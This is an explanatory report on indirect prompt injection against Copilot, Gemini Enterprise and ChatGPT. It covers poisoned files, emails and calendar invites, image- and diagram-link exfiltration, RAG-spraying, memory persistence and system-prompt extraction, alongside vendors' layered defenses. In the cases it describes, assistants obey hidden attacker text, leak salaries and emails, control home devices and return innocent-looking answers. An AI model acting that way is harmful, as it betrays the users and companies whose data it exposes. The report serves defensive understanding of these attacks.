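The button was a diagram made with Mermaid, a tool that turns a short written description into a flowchart or other chart. Copilot could display Mermaid diagrams, and their descriptions can include colors, shapes and links, which Logue used to make the diagram look like a button. Mermaid accepted no more than 200 characters on a line, so the hidden text included an instruction to split the code into pieces of at most 30 characters.

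After the click, the diagram turned into a small window showing whatever the attacker's server sent back. Logue had his server send a picture of Microsoft 365's real login screen, and the window disappeared after several seconds. Omar would probably assume that the login had worked or that Copilot had a fault, and he would have little left to show his IT department.

Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports that Logue based the gradual change of task on TaskTracker, Microsoft's research into detecting when a model drifts from the user's task. Neither that article nor BeyondMachines explains why Copilot's link filter didn't remove the button's address. It was probably because the address was inside a diagram description and not in a Markdown link. If so, two months after the EchoLeak disclosure, Logue had found another notation that the chat page could turn into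 a link but the filter couldn't recognize.

The attack needed Omar to click, which was an obstacle because he could close the chat or wonder why he had to log in to see a file he had just opened. But office workers log in to Microsoft services all the time, and this request came from an assistant his employer had provided. According to Cyber Security News, an earlier Mermaid attack on Cursor, an assistant for programmers, needed no click because the diagram loaded an image from an outside server.

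### The repair and the missing bounty

Logue discussed the problem at the DEF CON hacker conference with staff of the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles vulnerability reports. He sent a full report on August 15, 2025. According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft at first had trouble reproducing the attack, and Logue supplied videos. The company confirmed the vulnerability on September 8 and had fixed it by September 26.

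Microsoft removed working links from the diagrams in Copilot's answers. Copilot could still draw something that looked like a login button, but clicking it would do nothing. BeyondMachines doubted that the fix covered every version of the attack, though it gave no example of one that still worked.

Logue received no bounty because Microsoft didn't pay rewards for flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot "at the time", as daily.dev puts it. Zenity had received one for its attack on Copilot Studio, so the difference was in which product he tested, and it doesn't show that Microsoft thought his flaw unimportant. Microsoft now lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as eligible for bounties when researchers test it with a work or school account.

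### The email and the spreadsheet compared

| | EchoLeak | Logue's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Email from outside the company | Excel file with white text |
| Data reached | Anything in Copilot's context, including passages from SharePoint and OneDrive files | Recent work emails, which Copilot searched for on the attacker's instructions |
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot a question that retrieved the email | Asked for a summary of the file, then clicked a false login button |
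| Exit channel | Image address, requested through Microsoft Teams | Link in a Mermaid diagram |
| Fix | Server-side, May 2025; reportedly removes reference-style links and images from outside content | By September 26, 2025; no working links in diagrams |

Neither Aim, which used an email to reach files, nor Logue, who used a file to reach emails, demonstrated a poisoned file that stole other files from SharePoint or OneDrive. Such a file could plausibly have worked, because Copilot receives both emails and documents as text in its context, and the 2024 attack described by Embrace The Red could begin with either. Email was more convenient for an attacker, who needed only an address. A shared file first had to reach a place that Copilot searched, or the victim had to open it and ask about it.

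The two techniques would have been more dangerous together. An attacker could have used Logue's instructions to choose what Copilot looked for, and Aim's image to send it out without the user clicking anything. Nobody has shown this combination working, and Microsoft had reportedly fixed EchoLeak about three months before Logue sent his full report.

Both known fixes dealt mainly with links and images. Neither stopped Copilot from treating text in a document as an instruction. In July 2026, hidden text in a Word file could still make Copilot change the figures in a report, according to The Hacker News.

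## How did a shared Google Doc turn Gemini against its user's files?

GeminiJack was an attack on Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for companies. An outsider shared a Google Doc with an employee. When the employee later searched for something on the same subject, Gemini ran a second search on the outsider's behalf and sent out what it found. Noma Security's research group, Noma Labs, reported the flaw to Google in mid-2025 and published it that December.

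By then Google had known for at least a year that a shared document could control Gemini's answers. The security firm HiddenLayer had reported several examples in 2024, and Google had decided not to treat them as a security issue.

### HiddenLayer's tests in 2024

*New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* (Martin and Yeung, 2024) describes tests in which HiddenLayer researchers tried to control Gemini for Workspace from Gmail, Slides and Drive. Gemini appears in a sidebar beside these and Google's other office programs.

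In Gmail, Martin and Yeung sent themselves an email with instructions in white text. When the user asked about a trip to Cancun, Gemini warned that their password had been compromised and told them to change it at an address resembling Google's. The hidden text began with control tokens, the markers that separate one message from the next in a model's context. The researchers found that these tokens often made the instructions more effective but weren't essential. Zenity's ChatGPT attack relied on a similar imitation, using false page endings.

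In Slides, the instructions were in the speaker notes. Gemini summarizes a presentation automatically when the user opens it, so the user didn't have to ask anything. The summary was a five-line poem, and the first words of its lines formed a lyric from a 1980s pop song.

The Drive tests most resembled the later theft. Martin and Yeung had noticed that instructions in their slides occasionally affected Gemini's answers in Drive, so they put two documents in one account: a rant about bananas and a file named "Chopin" that contained hidden instructions. When they asked Gemini to summarize the banana document, it followed the instructions in "Chopin".

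The researchers then shared "Chopin" with a second account that had no banana document and asked Gemini for the same summary there. Gemini said it had found nothing about bananas but offered to summarize "Chopin", which showed that it could retrieve a file shared from someone else's account. When the researchers retitled the document to mention bananas, Gemini retrieved it and followed its hidden instructions. An outsider could therefore get a file into Gemini's context by giving it a title that matched something the user was likely to ask about.

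In these tests, Gemini gave the user a false or silly answer, but no data left the account. Google closed HiddenLayer's report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and told the researchers that it already knew about the problem in Slides. Martin and Yeung don't report Google's reasons, but it may have decided this because an assistant that summarizes documents will repeat some of what they contain. That reason is less convincing when Gemini answers a question about one document by following instructions in another.

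### A second search for the attacker

Gemini Enterprise answers employees' questions from sources that the company chooses in advance, which can include Gmail, Calendar and Docs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, once the company has set up these sources, the system has lasting access to them for every user's questions. Gemini Enterprise used Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud service for building search tools, for its searches, and the GeminiJack flaw affected that service too.

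For example, Grace works at a furniture company that has connected all three sources. A stranger shares a Google Doc named "Annual budget guide" with her. Noma says an attacker could do this without triggering a notification, so Grace may not know the document exists. It contains hidden instructions for Gemini to search for the word "salary" and put the results at the end of an image's web address.

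A week later, Grace asks Gemini Enterprise to show her the company's budgets. Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, quotes Noma's description of what happens next. Applied to Grace, it goes like this:

1. Gemini searches for budgets and places the best matches in its context. The stranger's guide is among them because it is about budgets.
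2. Gemini treats the guide's hidden text as a request and searches the connected sources again, this time for "salary". It finds an email in which Grace's manager lists her team's pay.
3. Gemini writes its answer, which includes an image whose address contains the text of that email.
4. Grace's browser requests the image from the attacker's server, and the email's text goes with the request.

Grace also gets the budgets she asked for. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that Gemini answered the employee's question and also carried out the attacker's instructions. Grace's answer therefore looks normal, unlike Nadia's, which might have made her suspicious because the poisoned agreement led ChatGPT to abandon her summary.

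Noma calls the attack zero-click because the employee never has to open the document and a routine search sets it off. The attacker could also use an email or a calendar invitation instead.

EchoLeak, an earlier email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also sent data out through an image without a click, but Aim's instructions told Copilot to send whatever it had retrieved for the employee's own question. With GeminiJack, the attacker chose the search terms, such as "confidential", "legal", "salary" and "API key", according to SecurityWeek. Grace's question only had to bring the guide into the context, so she didn't have to ask about anything secret.

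### How much could leave in one image

According to Paganini's summary, Noma claimed that an attacker could use a single poisoned item to steal years of emails, a complete calendar and entire collections of documents.

Sasi Levi, Noma's security research lead, told TechNadu for *New AI-Native Threat* that the researchers had not established the maximum amount of data one image address could carry, but had taken lengthy emails. That is more than the short API keys that Zenity took through ChatGPT, but far less than years of correspondence. An attacker would probably need many searches to empty a mailbox this way, because each search returns the passages that match its terms, and the model then has to copy them into an address.

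The document stays in the drive after the first theft, so each later search that retrieves it could leak more data. Noma's example involves "any employee" who searches for budgets, which suggests that one widely shared document could affect many people. However, each of them would need access to the document, and Gemini would have to rank it highly enough to use it.

Levi also told TechNadu that the image loaded because Google did not filter HTML, the language used to write web pages, out of the assistant's answers. An HTML image tag therefore reached the browser intact.

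The theft looked like a browser loading a picture to the company's security software. Noma argues that existing tools for preventing data leaks weren't built to notice an AI assistant sending data out. Noma sells security for AI systems, so it benefits from this argument, but the way the attack worked supports it. No malicious program ran on Grace's computer, and nobody stole her password.

### From the report to the repair

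Sources disagree on whether Google learned of GeminiJack in May or June 2025. Noma reported the flaw to Google the day it found it. Paganini gives that date as 05/06/25, which could mean May 6 or June 5. TechNadu gives May 6 and SecurityWeek gives May, while Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* give June.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google confirmed receipt of Noma's report in August and began working with Noma on a fix. They had resolved the problem by November, according to SC Media, and Noma published its findings on December 8. Companies were therefore exposed for at least five months after the report. Google told SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that the vulnerability had been mitigated.

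Google made at least two changes to fix the flaw. It changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with the systems that index and retrieve documents. It also separated the two products completely, so that Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model processes or retrieval as Gemini Enterprise. The separation makes a weakness in one product less likely to affect the other, but it can't protect Gemini Enterprise by itself, because the assistant still has to read employees' documents to answer their questions.

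SC Media quotes Noma's report as saying that the fix "addresses the core issue of instruction/content confusion". Taken literally, that is something David C doubts anyone can do with a language model. Levi told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details, so Noma didn't know whether Google had cleaned the retrieved text, changed the rules for parsing it or rebuilt the retrieval system. The researchers could have repeated their attack and seen it fail, but that wouldn't have confirmed that every version would fail.

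It is unclear from these accounts whether Google now filters image tags out of Gemini Enterprise's answers. That would be more useful to know, since such a filter would stop any future document that got past the other defenses from sending data out through image tags.

### Why Google said EchoLeak didn't apply

On June 13, 2025, two days after Aim disclosed EchoLeak, Google's security team published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*. According to the post, Gemini detects images from outside addresses and doesn't display them, so EchoLeak's method of getting data out is "not applicable to Gemini". Noma's researchers had already sent Google their report, which described data leaving through an outside image, whichever date for that report is right.

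The statement and the report concern different products. At the start of its post, Google defines "Gemini" as Gemini in Google Workspace (the sidebar that HiddenLayer tested) and the Gemini app (the chat program that anyone can use). Noma found the GeminiJack flaw in Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, which the post doesn't mention. GeminiJack therefore doesn't prove the statement false, but the statement never covered Gemini Enterprise's customers.

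A customer could easily miss the distinction because all of these products can read the same Gmail messages and Google Docs, and all but Vertex AI Search carry the Gemini name. If Google's post was accurate, Grace could have asked about budgets in the Docs sidebar without her browser loading the attacker's picture. Asking the same question in Gemini Enterprise would have leaked the email about salaries.

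The two products may also have handled notation differently. Google describes its protection as a "markdown sanitizer", but Noma's image was an HTML tag. Google may never have applied the filter to Gemini Enterprise, or may have applied one that recognized only Markdown, and Levi's explanation fits both possibilities.

Either would resemble the earlier gaps in ChatGPT's iPhone app, which lacked OpenAI's image check, and in Copilot's link filter. A company with several assistants has to apply the same protection to each one, for every notation that the page turns into an image.

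### The layers in Google's defense

The image filter is part of one of the five defense layers in Google's June 2025 post. Google also trained its Gemini 2.5 models on example attacks to make them more likely to ignore hidden instructions.

The first layer is a set of classifiers that check emails and files for malicious instructions before Gemini uses them. Google trained them partly on attacks that outside researchers had submitted for rewards, and was still rolling them out in June 2025. Gemini leaves out any retrieved material that looks malicious, and gives no answer if all of it does. The classifiers should catch messages like HiddenLayer's email about the compromised password. The stranger's budget guide would be harder to catch if the attacker phrased its instructions as an ordinary office request, which is how Aim's email got past Microsoft's classifier.

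Next, Google surrounds the material with reminders to do what the user asked and ignore any hostile instructions in it, a technique it calls "security thought reinforcement". Like labels that mark a document as data, these reminders can make Gemini less likely to follow hostile instructions but can't rule it out.

The third layer acts on Gemini's answer. It includes the image filter, which blocks outside images whether or not the model was deceived, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the document. For links, Gemini uses Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites, and replaces suspicious addresses with a note saying they were removed. Unlike the image filter, this requires judging whether a site is dangerous, and the post doesn't explain how Gemini would treat a new website with no history. Filtering answers also doesn't prevent every leak, because data can leave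 by other means. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a leak through Gemini's own web browsing that Google has since fixed.

Gemini also requires the user to confirm certain risky actions. In Google's example, a user tells Gemini to delete all their events on Saturday, and Gemini lists the three events and waits for approval. This would help against a document containing instructions to erase someone's calendar, but it probably wouldn't have interrupted an attack like GeminiJack, which needed only a search and an image. If Gemini required approval before every search, employees would have little reason to use it.

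The last layer is a notice to the user. When Gemini blocks something, it removes its response and shows a yellow banner that explains the removal and links to a help article. The notice may make the user more careful next time, but it appears only after another layer has blocked the attack.

Google gives no figures for how many attacks each layer stops or how many get through all five. It says the five layers together make attacks more difficult and expensive, a weaker claim than the one it makes about images.

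### Attacks through invitations and notifications

In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair used a poisoned calendar invitation to attack Gemini for Workspace. Most of their instructions made Gemini control the victim's apps and home devices rather than steal data. It deleted calendar events, started a Zoom video stream of the victim, and operated the windows, lights and boiler in the victim's apartment. Other instructions made it use the browser to find the victim's location and steal their emails. Google's statement about EchoLeak covered Gemini for Workspace, so blocking outside images had not prevented every method of stealing emails. Google had already thanked all three researchers by name in a June 2025 post for helping to test its defenses.

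A year later, Yair's employer, the security firm SafeBreach, reported getting past Google's new defenses by hiding instructions in foreign languages or in links (SafeBreach, 2026). The researchers again controlled devices in the home and also planted false information in the assistant's long-term memory. Google responded by updating its content classifiers, the layer of defense that depends most on recognizing what an attack looks like.

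The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes another invitation attack, from the security firm Miggo, that kept the stolen data inside Google Calendar. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions for Gemini in its description. When the user asked Gemini whether they had any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini summarized their private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the new event.

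An image filter could not have stopped this attack, because Gemini didn't put the data in a web address. The confirmation layer might have stopped it, but Gemini created the calendar event without asking the user. Google had given deleting an event as an example of a risky action, and creating one probably seemed harmless by comparison. Google has since fixed the flaw.

### Google's position in 2026

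By April 2026, Google's security team was describing indirect prompt injection as a problem you don't "solve" and move on from (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). The post covers Workspace with Gemini, so it doesn't describe what Google changed in Gemini Enterprise either.

Gavish says Google keeps its layers of defense up to date using new attacks drawn from its own staff, automated attack programs, outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each one, record it in a catalog and assign it to a team. Google then generates variations on it and uses them to retrain the classifiers and the model.

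Retraining takes time, so Google relies on fixed rules for urgent repairs. These include user confirmation, web address filtering, and limits on which tools Gemini may use in sequence. Staff can change the rules through a central settings system. Limits on sequences could be especially relevant to attacks like Miggo's, where Gemini read a stranger's invitation, searched the calendar and then created an event. Gavish doesn't say which sequences the rules forbid.

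Google measures each defense by running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other programs with that defense on and then off, which should show how much it contributes. Gavish writes that training has reduced the success rate of attacks, but he doesn't publish the rate before or after, so customers can't tell how often attacks still succeed.

According to Google's current help page on prompt injection, Gemini in Workspace may warn users about risky content, leave some of it out of an answer or refuse to answer. Google also advises users to be careful with Drive files from people they don't know and to report malicious ones. This advice is sensible for files the user has noticed, but it would not have helped Grace, who never saw the stranger's guide, or the owner of the second account in HiddenLayer's test, who asked about bananas and got an answer from somebody else's document.

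## How does a poisoned file get read, and how much must the victim do?

A poisoned file does nothing until an assistant reads it. Nadia gave her file to ChatGPT herself. Omar and Grace only asked ordinary work questions, and the assistant's search found text written by a stranger.

An assistant can also act without an employee asking it to. For example, a company might set up a customer-service agent that answers messages as they arrive, so anyone can trigger it by writing to it. Zenity's attack on Copilot Studio worked this way. *Pwn the Enterprise* identifies more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet and reports that those that dealt with outsiders, including by email, were vulnerable.

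The best-known attacks on assistants connected to a user's own accounts all required the user to ask the assistant for something. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes two ways into ChatGPT, one by email and one by file, so it has two rows in the table.

| Attack | Delivery | What the victim did | Why the assistant read it | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlayer (ChatGPT) | File sent to or shared with the victim | Uploaded the file and asked for a summary | The user supplied it | 0click |
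| EchoLeak (Copilot) | Email | Asked a question on a matching topic | Search selected it | Zero-click |
| GeminiJack (Gemini Enterprise) | Shared Google Doc, email or calendar invitation | Searched for a matching topic | Search selected it | Zero-click |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT), by email | Email | Asked for any task involving Gmail | ChatGPT read the inbox | Zero-click |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT), by file | File shared with the victim | Gave the file to ChatGPT | The user supplied it | One-click |

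### What "zero-click" means

If an attack requires the user to give ChatGPT a stranger's file, Zenity calls it "0click" and Radware calls it "one-click".

In *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury calls an attack "1click" if the user has to do something ill-advised, such as clicking a link, and "0click" if "the user has nothing tangible they can do to protect themselves". By this definition, a normal request doesn't count as a click. Zenity Labs regards uploading an untrusted file as something people do every day. Bargury labels his Gemini attacks "1click" because they end with the user doing something harmful on Gemini's advice, such as following a phishing link.

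Other descriptions suggest that the victim has to do less. Zenity's own summary page defines "0click" as requiring no user interaction, but claims only that "several scenarios" needed no user action. *0click Enterprise compromise* (2025), the abstract for a version of the talk at the WHY2025 hacker camp, uses the same definition. SecurityWeek reported that GeminiJack needed no user interaction and that sending the document was enough, but SC Media explains that the victim first had to make a relevant search.

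In its older sense, "zero-click" describes an attack that can infect a phone as soon as a message arrives, without the owner touching the screen. None of the attacks in the table meets that standard. They are zero-click only if normal use of the assistant doesn't count as a click, and even then AgentFlayer is a doubtful case.

A careful user in Nadia's position could have avoided the attack, at least in principle, by not giving ChatGPT a file from someone she didn't know. Omar and Grace did nothing with the stranger's document, so they could have protected themselves only if they had stopped asking the assistant questions.

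### Was sharing the file with a ChatGPT user enough?

Several journalists wrote that AgentFlayer needed nothing from the victim. TRT World's *Israeli cybersecurity firm reveals 'zero-click' hack targeting ChatGPT* (2025) described it as working "without any clicks or user action". The Decoder reported that sharing a document with someone was enough to compromise them. But the same article also said that once the document was in the user's Drive, a harmless request, such as asking for a summary of their last meeting with Sam, could trigger the hidden text.

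That request involves a different attack from the one in Zenity's step-by-step account, because the user doesn't upload or name the file and ChatGPT's search has to find it. The account documents only the upload, and the file's hidden text suited only an upload because it began by taking back a request for a summary.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the headlines made: an attacker could deliver the file by sharing it, but the theft began when the victim asked ChatGPT to do something. ChatGPT could plausibly have found the shared file by itself, because GeminiJack worked that way on another assistant, but this is less well documented. None of these accounts shows a key being stolen before the victim typed a request.

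### How a search ranks passages

When the user doesn't supply the file, the attacker needs the assistant's search to find it. Many search systems divide documents into passages and use an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The system converts the user's question in the same way, scores every passage against it and adds the few highest-scoring passages to the assistant's context.

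A common score is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

Here *q* is the question's list of numbers and *p* is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies each number in *q* by its counterpart in *p* and adds the results. If each list is treated as an arrow, the bottom divides by the lengths of both arrows, so that only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

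Suppose each text's embedding has just two numbers, one for how much the text concerns suppliers and one for how much it concerns staff leave. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has such a clear meaning.) Omar's question about setting up a new supplier becomes (4, 1), and the search returns two of the four passages.

| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to (4, 1) | Retrieved? |
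|---|---|---|---|
| Finance team's page on adding a supplier | (4, 2) | 0.98 | Yes |
| Stranger's "guide to suppliers" | (3, 2) | 0.94 | Yes |
| Colleague's note on paying suppliers while staff are away | (2, 3) | 0.74 | No |
| Leave policy | (0, 5) | 0.24 | No |

For the stranger's guide, the top of the fraction is 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14. The bottom is √17 × √13, or about 14.87, so the fraction is about 0.94.

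The formula doesn't include who wrote a passage, so a search that ranked by this score alone would treat the stranger and the colleague alike. The stranger's guide ranks above the colleague's note because it is closer to the question. A system can add other rules, such as favoring recent files or exact word matches, but the vendors don't publish enough about theirs for anyone to reproduce a ranking.

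For some requests, the assistant reads content without first ranking it by meaning. In the email version of ZombieAgent, the user could ask ChatGPT for any task involving Gmail, and ChatGPT came across the attacker's message while reading the inbox.

### Why EchoLeak's email covered so many topics

Now suppose Omar asks how much leave he can carry over to next year, a question with the embedding (1, 4). The leave policy scores 0.97 and the colleague's note 0.94. The stranger's guide scores only 0.74, so its instructions don't reach Copilot. If the stranger had added a section about leave, with the embedding (2, 5), that section would score 0.99 and rank first.

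Ravia calls this technique "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the technical name for answering from retrieved passages. The attacker spreads passages over many topics, either in several emails or in one long email that the search system divides up. Ravia writes that this works better than researching the victim and guessing what they will ask, which gives a relatively poor chance of retrieval because one passage matches only a narrow range of questions.

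Aim sent one long email in sections. Each section claimed to be the complete guide to an office subject, such as employee onboarding, common HR questions or leaves of absence. Each also repeated the attack instructions, because a search might return one section without the rest. Willison explains the sections as a way to match likely questions.

Aim had considered a subtler method, which was to scatter altered copies of the same instructions among many topics. Ravia's team expected that adding random characters to a text, or replacing some letters with similar-looking symbols, would change its embedding while leaving it readable to the language model. They tested this on text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI embedding model, and found that the similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall to 0.7.

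In the invented example, 0.7 would be a middling score. Ravia considers it very low for this model, which gave a higher score to the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". A similarity score is therefore informative only when compared with other scores from the same model.

Aim couldn't use the method on Copilot because it didn't know which embedding model Copilot used. Ravia assumes that Copilot ranks passages by embeddings to simplify his explanation, but says it may not. In Aim's test, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't say what share of questions worked.

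### How often poisoning succeeds in experiments

Academic researchers have measured retrieval more carefully than the companies that attacked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Most of the academic experiments concern a different harm, in which planted text makes a model give a false answer. The results are still relevant to poisoned files because the search must retrieve the planted text in both cases.

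*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced the attack. The attacker chose a question and a false answer, then added five malicious texts to a database of millions. The model gave the attacker's answer 90% of the time. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, describes each of these texts as having two parts, one that helps the search find the text and one that steers the model's answer.

The 90% figure was measured under conditions that favored the attacker, who knew the question in advance and could plant several texts for it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the retrieved results include more poisoned texts than texts with the correct answer. It proposes an alternative, CorruptRAG, and compares it with four earlier attacks on three datasets. CorruptRAG's planted claims can also affect answers to related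 questions that the attacker didn't choose.

Attackers probably have less need to outnumber correct texts when they want to steal data. A false claim about a company's founding date competes with every passage that gives the right date, but an instruction to search for passwords faces no such competition, because an ordinary budget or leave policy doesn't contain an instruction not to search for them. One retrieved passage may be enough, as it was in EchoLeak and GeminiJack.

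Research from 2026 assumes an attacker more like an outsider with one file. *DenialRAG* (2026) assumes that the attacker can plant a single document and knows nothing about the system's internals. It argues that this is more realistic because an attacker may be able to edit one public paragraph or one entry in a company's knowledge base, but not coordinate several edits. Its planted passage names the correct answer, rejects it and gives a reason to prefer the false one.

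*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested how the size of the collection affects such an attack. It created one malicious document for each of 3,452 questions and measured how often that document reached the top ten results and how often the model gave the attacker's answer. Both rates fell overall as the collection grew, because each malicious document competed with more documents. An employee's drive usually holds far fewer documents than these research collections, which may help an attacker, but many of those files may cover the same subject as the malicious one and compete with it.

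Participants in the experiment also rated how suspicious the documents were. They flagged 14.7% of the malicious documents and 7.3% of 150 harmless ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064), but the test could reliably detect only larger differences, and *SilentRetrieval* warns against concluding that readers can't tell the two apart. The low rate of flagging does suggest that employees asked to look out for strange documents would miss most of the malicious ones.

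*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), which is more directly about indirect prompt injection, divides a malicious text into an attack fragment, which contains the instructions, and a trigger fragment, which serves only to get the text retrieved. The trigger is ten tokens long by default. The experiments used BEIR, a collection of tests covering several kinds of search. One method used for comparison puts the expected question in front of the instructions. Earlier work had found this about as effective as triggers calculated with full access to the embedding model. Aim's headings used a looser version of this method, targeting subjects instead of exact questions.

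The attack also depends on what the model does with the retrieved file. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which also plants one document per question, requires the search to find the poisoned text and the model to adopt its claim. If a search retrieved a file for half of a user's questions and the model followed it in one-fifth of those cases, the attack would work on one question in ten. The retrieval figure in *ToxicRAG* can also overstate how often the search finds the document written for a given question, because it counts any planted document as a hit.

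Processing between the two steps can interfere with the attack. Many systems split documents into chunks, which may separate the words that attract the search from the instructions. Some also rerank the results with a second model before passing on the best ones. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) examines poisoning under both conditions. Attack success rates measured on a simple test system may therefore be higher than those on a commercial assistant.

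There is much less data on the commercial assistants themselves. Radware reports a 100% success rate for an improved version of ZombieAgent that it sent to OpenAI in September 2025, but doesn't say how many attempts this was based on.

### Can an assistant search a stranger's shared file by default?

Ranking matters only if the search covers the file. Sharing a file gives the user permission to open it, but a search system may still leave it out, for example because it indexes only the user's own folders. It is not established whether ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini currently search files from outsiders by default. The vendors' promises to respect permissions don't settle this, because they limit what the assistant may read but don't guarantee that it searches all of it.

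The evidence is strongest for Gemini. In HiddenLayer's 2024 test, Gemini retrieved a document shared from another account. A year later, Noma reported the same weakness in Gemini Enterprise. TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* quotes Sasi Levi as saying the instructions could be in a "shared or externally contributed document". Both tests came before Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval systems, so they don't show what happens now.

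Bargury's claim that an attacker needed only an email address suggests that ChatGPT's Google Drive connector could reach a shared file. The documented upload doesn't show that the connector would have found the file unaided. The EchoLeak test shows that Copilot could search outside emails in early 2025, but it doesn't show whether Copilot could search a OneDrive file that a stranger shares from another organization.

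A company can test whether its own settings let outsiders' files enter the assistant's context. Someone uses an outside account to share a harmless document containing an invented product name and price, and an employee later asks the assistant for that product's price. If the assistant answers correctly, outsiders' files can enter its context. A wrong answer doesn't rule this out, because the system may not have indexed the document yet or may have ranked it too low.

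Blocking outside files would not prevent attacks by the company's own staff. Zenity Labs warns that a malicious insider could add hidden instructions to every document they can edit, or send colleagues long, trustworthy-looking files in the hope that someone uploads one. Those files would already be where employees expect the assistant to search.

### How long a poisoned file stays dangerous

A poisoned file that doesn't match a user's question today may match one next month. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls this retrieval-dependent persistence. The instructions stay in a document, email or calendar invitation and take effect whenever a search retrieves them. In retrieval-independent persistence, the attacker gets instructions into the assistant's long-term memory, where they can affect every later conversation, whatever the user asks.

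The group analyzed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Its table marks nine as retrieval-dependent, including EchoLeak and GeminiJack, and six as retrieval-independent, including ZombieAgent. The AgentFlayer entry covers Zenity's attack on Cursor, so the table doesn't classify the Google Drive attack.

Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages, from entering the context to achieving the attacker's aim, and argue that attacks have come to use more of them. Their earliest examples used two or three stages, and some recent ones used five. They put the number that used at least four at 21 or more in the abstract, but at 15 or more in the introduction. They chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so their table is better evidence of what attackers could do than of how often they do it. They also understate the victim's part, as the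 press did. They write that "merely sharing" a Google Doc triggered GeminiJack, although the employee still had to run a search.

ZombieAgent combines the two forms of persistence. The victim gave ChatGPT a poisoned file once, and the file's instructions put two rules in ChatGPT's memory. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to read an email from the attacker with a particular subject line and carry out its instructions. Whenever the user mentioned something sensitive, ChatGPT was to save it to memory.

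OpenAI had tried to prevent this by stopping ChatGPT from using memory after it had used a connector in the same chat. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read the rules in its memory first and then open Gmail. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, 2025. Until then, deleting the file would not have removed the attacker's rules from ChatGPT's memory.

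## Why does the model obey the file, and can it be taught not to?

Once a search retrieves a stranger's file, the attack works only if the model treats the text as instructions. Developers try to prevent this by labeling the text, filtering it before it reaches the model, and training the model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. Each method makes attacks succeed less often, but none has stopped them all.

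### How Copilot labels a retrieved file

In July 2024, a year before he presented the ChatGPT attack, Tamir Ishay Sharbat tried to find out what Copilot's model receives when a user asks about a file. Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot's RAG System* describes his method. He asked Copilot to summarize a document, so that it would retrieve the file, and then to print its own prompt backwards as part of a word game. Most of the answers were close to random, but after dozens of attempts Copilot printed the file's contents along with text he hadn't written, including the file's title, type and last-modified time. He used some of this text in a new request, and Copilot printed the passage again with its labels.

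Copilot's model received Microsoft's system instructions, then the user's request, then the retrieved files. Each file began with its details, followed by the word "Snippet" and the text. Zenity Labs' *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages* reports a similar layout for emails, with the sender's name and address and the time of arrival. A model can invent such details when asked for them, but the ones Copilot printed matched the real file. Microsoft may have changed the layout since.

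Sharbat compares Copilot's labels to the quotation marks that attackers exploit in SQL injection, because the labels were also text that anyone could type. Copilot could still follow the instructions in an email that was correctly labeled as coming from a stranger's address.

### Text that people can't see

A Word file stores text separately from its formatting. Copilot for Word removes color and font size before it passes a document to the model, according to The Hacker News, so the model receives hidden text in the same form as visible text.

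A vendor could delete any text that readers can't see, which would probably have stopped the attack in the agreement that Nadia uploaded to ChatGPT. But the software would have to work out what each page looks like to a person. It couldn't simply delete all white text, because white text is normal in a dark table heading. Attackers can also keep instructions out of sight by putting them on page 40 of a long report or in an email that nobody opens. Hiding the text keeps the victim from noticing the instructions, but the model would follow them even if they were visible.

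### False endings and plausible reasons

The hidden passage in Zenity's ChatGPT attack falsely marked the end of the document. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, used a related trick on Copilot in Outlook, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. He sent an email containing a fake result from one of Copilot's tools, and Copilot reported that the organization was under cyberattack.

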